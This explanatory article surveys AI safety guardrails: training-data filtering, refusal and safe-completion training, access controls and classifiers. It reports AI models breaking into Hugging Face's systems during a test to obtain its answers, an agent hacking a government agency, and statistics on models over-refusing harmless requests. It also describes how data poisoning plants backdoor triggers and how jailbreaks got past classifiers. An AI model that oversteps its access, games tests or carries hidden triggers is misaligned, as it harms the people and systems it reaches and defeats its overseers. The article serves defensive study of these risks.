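# Guardrails across the AI pipeline: training, access, applications, users and testing before release

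## What a guardrail is and where in the pipeline one can be placed

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing code, creating pictures and using a computer on someone's behalf. The organisations that train them seldom deal directly with every user, because other companies rent or download the models and build products on them. Several parties may stand between the model and the user, and each can add protections or leave them out.

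A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. People in the field use the two words interchangeably. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives nearly the same definition. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) divides guardrails into technical ones (tools and automated controls) and procedural ones (processes that work only if people follow them). Examples of guardrails include a filter that blocks messages, a contract clause that forbids a use, and having an employee read the complaints every morning.

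The model developer is the organisation that trains a general-purpose model. The application builder turns that model into a product for a particular use, and the end user is whoever uses the finished product. Bengio and colleagues call the application builder a "downstream AI developer", and the World Economic Forum calls it an "AI model adapter". One company can hold two roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and runs ChatGPT on it.

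How much each party can do depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Bengio and colleagues divide release more finely into seven levels, from a model that no outsider can access to a full release of weights, data and code. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service on their hosted models.

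### One request, there and back

Suppose a small company sells a homework tutor for 13- to 17-year-olds. It pays for access to another company's hosted model and has written the rest: the sign-up page, the chat window and a library of textbook chapters. A 15-year-old asks the tutor why her mother keeps the bleach and the toilet cleaner in separate cupboards.

Some safeguards took effect before she typed anything. The model developer chose what to leave out of the training data and used refusal training to teach the model to decline harmful requests. The tutoring company decided who could use its service, perhaps by asking users their age and emailing a parent.

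The student's message goes first to the company's own server, where a classifier can examine it. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that the company can block the harmful ones or pass them to a person. The server then attaches the system prompt, the standing instructions an application builder gives the model before the user writes. The tutor's system prompt might tell the model to explain rather than write essays, keep to school subjects, and assume the reader is a minor. The server may also attach material it has fetched, such as a textbook page or a website the student linked to.

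In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as fetched material, and those instructions turn the model against its user or operator. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The student would be the attacker in a jailbreak and a victim in an injection, so defending against one does not automatically protect against the other. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* that preceded the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input designed to get round safeguards. Its finding that attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts should therefore not be read as a figure for hidden instructions alone.

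The question, instructions and attachments now go to the hosting service, which checks the key that identifies the company's account, enforces volume limits, and can run its own classifiers. The model then computes an answer, and this is where its refusal training works or fails. The host can start monitoring before the text is finished. In the same update, Bengio and colleagues name five places where monitoring can act: the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and the outputs. The host can also keep logs, search them later for patterns of abuse, and close an account.

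On its way back, the answer passes through the company's server again, where a second filter can check for things the host has no reason to check, such as whether the answer is suitable for a 15-year-old. This answer should pass, because why bleach and acid make chlorine gas is ordinary chemistry. Declining to explain it would be over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. The company can also place a button for reporting problems, or a route to a teacher, around the answer on her screen.

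The path has more steps if the tutor is an agent, a model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a database or a code interpreter. A tutor that can send email, for example, might email the wrong teacher. The builder has to decide which tools to connect, which actions a person must approve first, and whether to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect.

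If the company had downloaded an open-weight model, it would have had to set up any guardrails at the hosting stage itself, and there might have been none. The World Economic Forum notes that creators of downloadable models have difficulty tracking how they are used, and that users may be able to bypass the guardrails.

### Who can see what

The places in the pipeline where a guardrail can act fall into four layers: training, access, application and users. Testing before release checks all four and has its own row in the table.

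| Layer | Who controls it | What that party can see | What it cannot see | How to check the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer | Training data; the model's internals, so far as anyone can interpret them; behaviour in its own tests | Which products others will build, and for whom | Attacks on the model without outside filters; counts of over-refusal |
| Access | Model developer or hosting partner | Requests and answers; the account that sent them; patterns across customers | The age and situation of the person behind an account; anything that runs on a downloaded copy | Attempts to slip past classifiers and customer checks; counts of false alarms |
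| Application | Application builder | The product's purpose, its system prompt, its tools, its users' past conversations | How the developer trained the model; abuse of the same model in other products | Tests of the finished product, with realistic conversations and with attacks |
| Users | Application builder, often with parents, schools or carers | Stated age, hours of use, complaints | True age, if the user lies; what happens after the app closes | Trials with the people the product serves; records of complaints and incidents |
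| Testing before release | Model developer, sometimes with outside evaluators; application builder for its own product | Behaviour on the tests they run | Behaviour in situations nobody tried | Comparison of test results with later incidents |

The hosting service processes everything the student writes, but it learns that she is 15 only if the company passes that on. The company has her stated age but can see almost nothing of what happens inside the model. Neither can tell whether she is asking because she has a chemistry test or because she has just mixed the two bottles.

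### Three sources of harm

Misuse is harm that the user intends. Such a user is an adversary who can reword a request after each refusal or split it into parts that look innocent. Refusal training, customer checks and classifiers mostly guard against misuse.

A model can fail without anyone intending harm. The tutor may get a safety rule for the school laboratory wrong, or an agent may do something that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. They did so without instructions during an internal cybersecurity test, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, and were trying to get the answers to the test. Vetting customers could not have stopped this, because no customer was involved. The relevant safeguard was a limit on what the models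 could reach. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June. That is the first known attack of its kind on a government agency, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

Harm to vulnerable users or to third parties is harder to see from inside the system, since the model may be working exactly as its makers intended. A panel convened by Stanford University warned in November 2026 that companion chatbots and AI toys for children simulate affection and often lack the necessary protections, as Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported. The panel also cited an experiment in which people talked with an AI designed to agree with them. They came away less willing to resolve conflicts and surer that they were right, and they preferred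 the flattering answers. A filter that looks for forbidden content has nothing to catch in such a conversation. Third parties are worse placed still. Fake intimate images made without consent grew by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025, on the figures Infobae gives, and the people shown in them may never have opened the product that made them. (This case is misuse as well; the categories overlap.)

Engineers of cars and aircraft faced a version of this problem long ago. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how they first concentrated on failures, then also began to ask whether a system is safe when it does what its designers intended. That depends on where the system operates. The paper's example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the main controls are reliable control software and a limit on the force the robot can apply to frail people, while in a factory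 the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Similarly, the tutor's plain account of how to cut calories would suit a biology assignment but could harm a 14-year-old with an eating disorder.

Bengio and colleagues also separate malicious use from malfunction. Their remaining category, systemic risk, covers society-wide effects such as job losses and has no direct counterpart in the tutor example.

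### Two questions that tests can answer

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including what harm it could help with, while a safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections hold. For the tutoring company, a capability evaluation would test whether the underlying model can write a passable essay on *Macbeth*, which it certainly can. A safeguard evaluation would test whether the tutor, with its system prompt and filters switched on, will hand over that essay after a class of teenagers has spent an afternoon trying to get it. Testing a system by trying to make it fail, much as the teenagers do here, is called red teaming.

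Developers use capability evaluations to decide how much protection a model needs. Many have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI strengthened its protections accordingly. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the added protections work, since reaching a threshold shows only what the model can do. Even good results on those tests have limits. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

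Some developers collect such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format comes from industries where the use is known in advance, and McDermid and colleagues stress that the definition includes a specific application and a defined operating environment. The tutoring company could specify both, but the developer of the underlying model can only guess at most of its future uses.

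### Where the weight should rest

Each place in the pipeline has its advocates, whose claims in brief are these:

- Training: protection inside the model goes along into every product, however careless the builder.
- Access: whoever runs the servers can see abuse across many customers, change a filter quickly and cut an abuser off.
- Application: only the builder knows what the product is for, and so what counts as harm in it.
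- Users: harm falls on particular people, and protection should fit their age and circumstances.
- Testing before release: nobody should rely on a safeguard that has not withstood a serious attempt to break it, and a bad result should stop the launch.

Few people propose relying on a single guardrail. Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails the others can still prevent harm. They compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection but which together cut the risk substantially. They also include safeguards in wider society, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. They expect the approach to help with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less with systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, but it clearly concludes that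 layering makes systems more robust, and the 2025 update found developers adopting the strategy. OpenAI, for example, combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of threats. Extra layers add less protection if they tend to fail together.

The dispute is over how much to rely on the model developer and how much on the application's builder. The World Economic Forum urges "shifting left", a software engineering term for putting guardrails in at the earliest stage possible, which means relying more on the developer. McDermid and colleagues come from a tradition in which risk can be assessed only in the context of an application, which means relying more on the builder, though they hope the two approaches can be reconciled. For the tutoring company, the decision is partly about money. It can spend its few weeks before launch testing attacks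 on its own product, improving its age check, or doing neither if it trusts the developer to have done enough.

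## The case for building safeguards into the model during training

The main reason to focus on training is that one team does the work once and every company that builds on the model benefits. If the tutoring company does nothing about safety before launch, it still gets whatever safeguards its supplier trained into the model, and so do the supplier's other customers.

A trained safeguard can also use what the model has learned about a subject. A keyword filter reacts to "bleach" in any context, but a model that can explain why bleach and acid make chlorine can tell a question about storing cleaning products from a request for instructions to make the gas, even if the words are misspelled. And when a developer publishes the weights, training is nearly the only safeguard that remains in place, because anyone who runs the model can remove an external filter.

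How well this works depends on whether the developer is trying to shape what the model knows or how it behaves.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Nearly all of its knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability gained in pre-training is extremely hard to remove afterward. The obvious response is to filter dangerous documents out of the data before training starts.

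The best-known test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. To build the filter, they used another model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version removed every training document with at least two of those terms, 8.42% of the main collection, because they preferred losing harmless biology to missing something dangerous. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of pre-training, and restored nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

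O'Brien and colleagues tested models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to building a weapon, such as how researchers modify viruses, but did not test whether a model can help build one. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

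The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing material for 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjusting the weights) and 305 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this attack throughout, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled the post-training safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

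Filtering the training data doesn't protect against misuse if the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A filtered model that can search the web can get missing information that way too. The researchers fairly point out that a person who can find the abstract could also read it. A post-training method called circuit breaking helped by scrambling the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, so that it handled the material poorly even with the text supplied. Filtering and circuit breaking together held up better than either alone against several kinds of attack, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text got through every defence the researchers tried.

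Running 10,000 steps costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of undoing the safeguard at under $100, assuming the attacker already has a suitable collection of data. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that the computing was cheap but hoped that scarce data would hold attackers back. The question sets and documents they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The filter's protection therefore depends on how hard the missing documents are to find. It offers a good deal of protection against a lone amateur but little against a well-equipped laboratory.

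In later tests in 2026, Rathi and Radford measured how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only individual tokens. In their largest models, removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000 would have. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with model size.

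Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that process proteins instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viruses fell, more so in the larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. But the loss was uneven, with retroviruses accounting for most of it, and fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance at a cost of about $80 at most. Scarcity of data offered no protection here because the sequences come from a public database. The larger effect in larger models is encouraging, but all of these models are small next to commercial ones, so applying the finding to commercial models is still an extrapolation.

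Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents and loses it when they are removed, but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness or eagerness to comply without any particular document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Removing knowledge does not necessarily stop a model from recognising what it should refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, the models learned to do so better than an unfiltered one did.

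Some knowledge is too useful to remove. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 update that strong coding skills, for example, are valuable to both customers and attackers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to keep such knowledge without giving it to everyone. During pre-training, the developer steers what the model learns about a sensitive subject into separate modules, then leaves those modules out of the public version and keeps them for trusted users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, leaving a module out had much the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data.

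It is hard to establish what companies do in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail. Its developer removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but left filters aimed at individual harms for later, so the filtering was considerably less extensive than in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that frontier model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biology partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training.

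### Documents that outsiders plant

Training affects the model wherever it is used, which helps attackers as well as developers. Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can post. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents, hoping they will end up in the training data and teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase.

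*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. People had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. The researchers trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. Each poisoned document began like a normal one, then had the trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which was only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

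Producing gibberish on command is more a nuisance than a danger, but Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also fine-tuned a finished model on examples in which harmful questions with a trigger got harmful answers, after which the trigger switched off the model's refusals. Again, the absolute number of bad examples mattered most. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

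Follow-up work has made the threat look more practical. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied public discussion pages as a way to get poisoned text into training data, and built a method for estimating how much of that text remains after developers clean the data for training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned only the pre-training data, then put the model through full, clean post-training that included safety examples. The resulting agent, which worked at a computer's command line, still carried the backdoor.

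Screening has not kept up with data poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several standard detectors, including a language model acting as judge, on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 good ones. Most caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. Ordinary safety tests are also poor at finding backdoors, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. If the tutor's underlying model has a backdoor, the tutor inherits it along with the good training, and the company has no practical way of knowing.

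### From ratings to written rules

Most models have learned things that could be used to cause harm, so developers also train them in how to respond. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. It works, but Bengio and colleagues note that raters can be inconsistent or systematically wrong, and that their ratings don't cover cases they never saw. Developers have tried giving raters tools, sometimes other models, to help them find errors.

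Feedback can also come from a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a short list of written principles (the constitution), and later uses the same list to choose the better of two answers. This saves a great deal of human labour. It also puts the rules in a document that people can read and argue about, instead of leaving them implicit in thousands of individual ratings.

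OpenAI went further by training models to reason about the rules before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called deliberative alignment. The developer takes a risky request, attaches the written policy for that kind of risk, and asks a reasoning model to consult the policy before answering. A second model with access to the policy discards any examples with unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the remaining requests, keeps the reasoning that refers to it, and trains a model on these examples. The model therefore learns to recall and apply rules that are no longer included in the request. Reinforcement learning follows.

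Training does not seem to make a model take in its rules completely, since models handle harmful requests better when the rules are written out for them again. According to xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests, and was more precise about which requests it refused, when the system prompt contained the refusal policy. Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own chat site, where the system prompt included safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. The tutoring company therefore gets the trained safeguards without any effort, but it gets the benefit of extra instructions only if it writes them.

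Adversarial training is meant to make the trained behaviour withstand attacks. The developer invents attacks that draw out harmful answers, or uses a model to generate them, then trains the target model to resist them. A variant alters the model's internal signals directly instead of using prompts, which brings out bad behaviour that nobody has yet found a prompt for. This training has made models harder to attack, but attackers still have the easier job because they need only one approach that the training missed. Bengio and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants recorded more than 60,000 successful attacks.

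### What refusal tests count

Developers test this layer for both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. They send the model plainly harmful requests and count how many get a harmless answer, then send harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count how many it declines. They need both results because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first test but be useless.

Recent Claude models score close to the maximum on tests of harmful requests. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. The rate reached 99.78% with Opus 4.5, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* called the test saturated. It considered refusals of harmless requests the real test by then. These had risen from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5, and chemical weapons, cybersecurity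 and human trafficking were among the main subjects.

Figures for 2026 show that a model can refuse fewer harmless requests than another while answering more harmful ones. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded safely to 97.84% of harmful requests, against 99.27% for Opus 4.6, and had an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, against 0.71%. If those rates held in use, Opus 4.6 would decline 71 out of 10,000 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and Mythos Preview would decline 6. Out of 10,000 harmful questions, Opus 4.6 would give a harmful answer to 73 and Mythos Preview to 216. Nearly all of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. The 97.84% average hides this weakness, so a developer who relied on it might discover the problem only after using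 the model in a tutor for teenagers.

Making a model less likely to comply with malicious requests can also make it more likely to refuse legitimate ones, and vice versa. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

These tests mostly use single requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and a model can do well on them without handling the cases in between well. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 therefore has sections on harder harmful and harmless requests, conversations with several turns, and requests whose context is ambiguous.

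### Requests with an innocent and a harmful reading

Yuan and colleagues give an example of the last sort. Someone asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The person might be preparing a fireworks display, doing a physics exercise or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered in full. When the researchers reworded the request to sound slightly more sinister, o3 refused outright, though the request was for the same information.

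Refusal training requires the model to judge the person's intent, but here the request does not make that intent clear, and better training cannot supply the missing information. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5, instead has the model consider whether its answer would give real help to someone who meant harm. The model may answer fully, give general guidance without the operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. It still refuses requests that openly state harmful intent.

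The mechanism is a simple product. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

In a made-up example, a complete wiring plan might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might get *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that leaves out the numbers but points to the fire-safety standards and offers a checklist for the supplier might get *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it. GPT-5 answered the pyrotechnics request in roughly this way.

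Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, and were also more helpful. Because GPT-5 is better than o3 in other ways too, they trained a matched pair of models that differed only in the safety method. On ambiguous requests, the gains in this pair were smaller but in the same direction. GPT-5's unsafe answers were less harmful than o3's. On biology questions, 14.7% of them were of moderate or high harm, against 42.7% for o3. OpenAI was testing its own method, but outside reviewers who did not see its policy also preferred the new answers.

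Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them. They also reworded every ambiguous request four times without changing its meaning. On average, models gave safe answers to all the wordings in only 53% of the sets. In another 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

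General answers were a weak safeguard. When the model stayed on the risky topic but kept to a high level, the grader judged its answer unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than when the model simply answered the question. When the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail, the figure was 19%. This gap is wide, though the exact percentages deserve some caution because the grader was itself a language model and disagreed with human annotators most on ambiguous requests.

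Uppaal and colleagues also showed each model the requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be right. GPT-5.4 often replied, correctly, that it should hold back or refuse. So GPT-5.4 often had the understanding that the case for training relies on, but this understanding did not reliably control its answers.

Suppose the girl who asked the tutor about the cupboards then asks how much chlorine a bottle of each cleaner would make in a closed bathroom. She may have homework on amounts of gas, she may be planning to hurt herself or someone else, or she may have just mixed the bottles. Explanations and hazardous substances were both among the weaker areas in *OpenSafeIntent*, and explaining things is most of what a tutor does. Its results suggest that a vague account of how the gas builds up would be a poor compromise. A better answer would tell her to get into fresh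 air if she has already mixed anything, then work through the same kind of calculation with baking soda and vinegar, which give off carbon dioxide. If the question was homework, this would teach her the method but leave her to do the chlorine calculation herself.

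## The case for controlling who can reach the model and what they can ask of it

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to judge them by their wording, which can be the same whoever sends them. A hospital's security team trying to fix its software and a gang trying to extort the hospital would both give the model the same code and ask where it is weak. A model that judges only the request must help both of them or neither. The company that runs the servers can do better because it can learn about its customers before deciding whether to allow a request.

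A host that controls access to its model can give a security team an answer that it withholds from an anonymous account. It can also compare a request with the same account's earlier requests. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the host can update a filter for every customer the same day and close the account that used the jailbreak. It can do none of this for a model that people have downloaded and run themselves, so this is also an argument for keeping the most capable models hosted.

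### Releasing a model to a few organisations first

The simplest control is to withhold a model, or to offer it to a few organisations first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the company did not intend to make it generally available and kept it for selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) counts about 200 of them, including the US government, and reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to repair such flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

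In June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that limit its answers on cybersecurity and other high-risk subjects. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to selected security defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, as Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reported.

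The defenders' head start ends when someone else releases an equally capable model without the controls. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers models released up to October 2025 and cites outside estimates that open models were then four to eight months behind proprietary ones. AISI calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to prepare, but a developer cannot prolong it by staging its own release.

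### Finding out who the customer is

A host that wants to open a restricted version to some customers has to check who they are. In a trusted-access programme, an organisation applies, shows who it is and what it wants the model for, and gets an account with looser filters. For ordinary accounts, a host might ask only for a payment card and an email address.

The host has to examine traffic as well as vet customers, because even a careful check of an organisation doesn't show who sends each request. Requests carry only the organisation's key. The tutoring company's key would look the same whether the request came from a pupil, one of its programmers, or a thief who had copied the key from a laptop. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also come from internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that pass prompts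 along, where nobody logs in to the AI service directly.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A host can run classifiers on every request and answer without retraining the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how Anthropic built and tested its own. The researchers began with a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A model without refusal training then wrote example questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results.

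One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token whether the complete text will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a set threshold, the system stops the answer. When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the list, generate fresh examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 of them actively took part, and the company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. No submission got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

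The attackers had to get all ten answers because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who gets stuck at one of them cannot finish. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten steps, their chance of getting through all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model like this to argue that a safeguard that sometimes fails can still prevent most of the harm. They concede that real steps aren't independent or equally difficult, and a determined person can also look for the missing step elsewhere.

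The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The team then built an improved version with a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller, cheaper classifiers. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, though by more on questions about chemistry, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attack by people, but they never tested the improved version.

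Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with refusal training by running a tenth of the attackers' prompts against the model with different protections in place. Refusal training alone stopped very few of them, lowering the success rate from about 16% to about 14%. Adding the classifier on requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5%. The comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage, because the attackers had often disguised their questions to get past the classifiers.

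Later tests revealed weaknesses in the design. The classifier that checked answers did not have the request as input, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that processes the request and answer together. This increased the computation needed for classification by half, so they looked for a less demanding check to run first.

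They settled on a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes. Training sets the weights so that the sum is high when the text is turning harmful, and a running average over recent tokens keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm. The probe costs almost nothing to run. It watches all the traffic and passes on only the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a full classifier. The system then combines their scores:

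*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

A higher *z* means harm is more likely. The probe and the classifier together caught more than either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They recorded a serious flaw if a method of attack got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

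| Version | Computing cost (oldest version = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

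The table gives compute relative to the oldest classifiers, not to the model they protect. The saving is large and clear, but the evidence on robustness is thinner. Testers found one flaw in the newest version in 198,000 attempts. At the rate found for the version with two classifiers in sequence, that many attempts would have turned up one or two, so the result doesn't show that the newest version is stronger. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence that the programme had missed.

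### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a host receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages, or 950, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,990. Of the 10,940 messages it flags, only 8.7% are harmful.

Reducing false alarms makes the classifier's flags much more reliable. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless messages, a million messages would produce about 500 false alarms, and roughly two thirds of all flags would be right if one message in a thousand were harmful. But serious questions about weapons may be much rarer than that. With only ten harmful messages in the million, fewer than 2% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

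The right response to a flag depends on these numbers. Blocking one answer is a small nuisance to an innocent user, while closing the account could shut down a business. Hosts therefore do better to look for repeated flags before they ban anyone. At the 1% rate, an innocent person who sent three messages would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting three false flags if the classifier's errors were independent. In practice the errors are correlated, because a toxicology lecturer asks similar questions all term, and a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next. So a person should look at the conversations before the host closes the account.

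Account monitoring also makes classifiers harder to defeat. Participants in a bounty programme can keep trying after thousands of failures, but a host can ban a real attacker after a few dozen blocked requests. The attacker then has to open new accounts, which is harder if the host checks identities.

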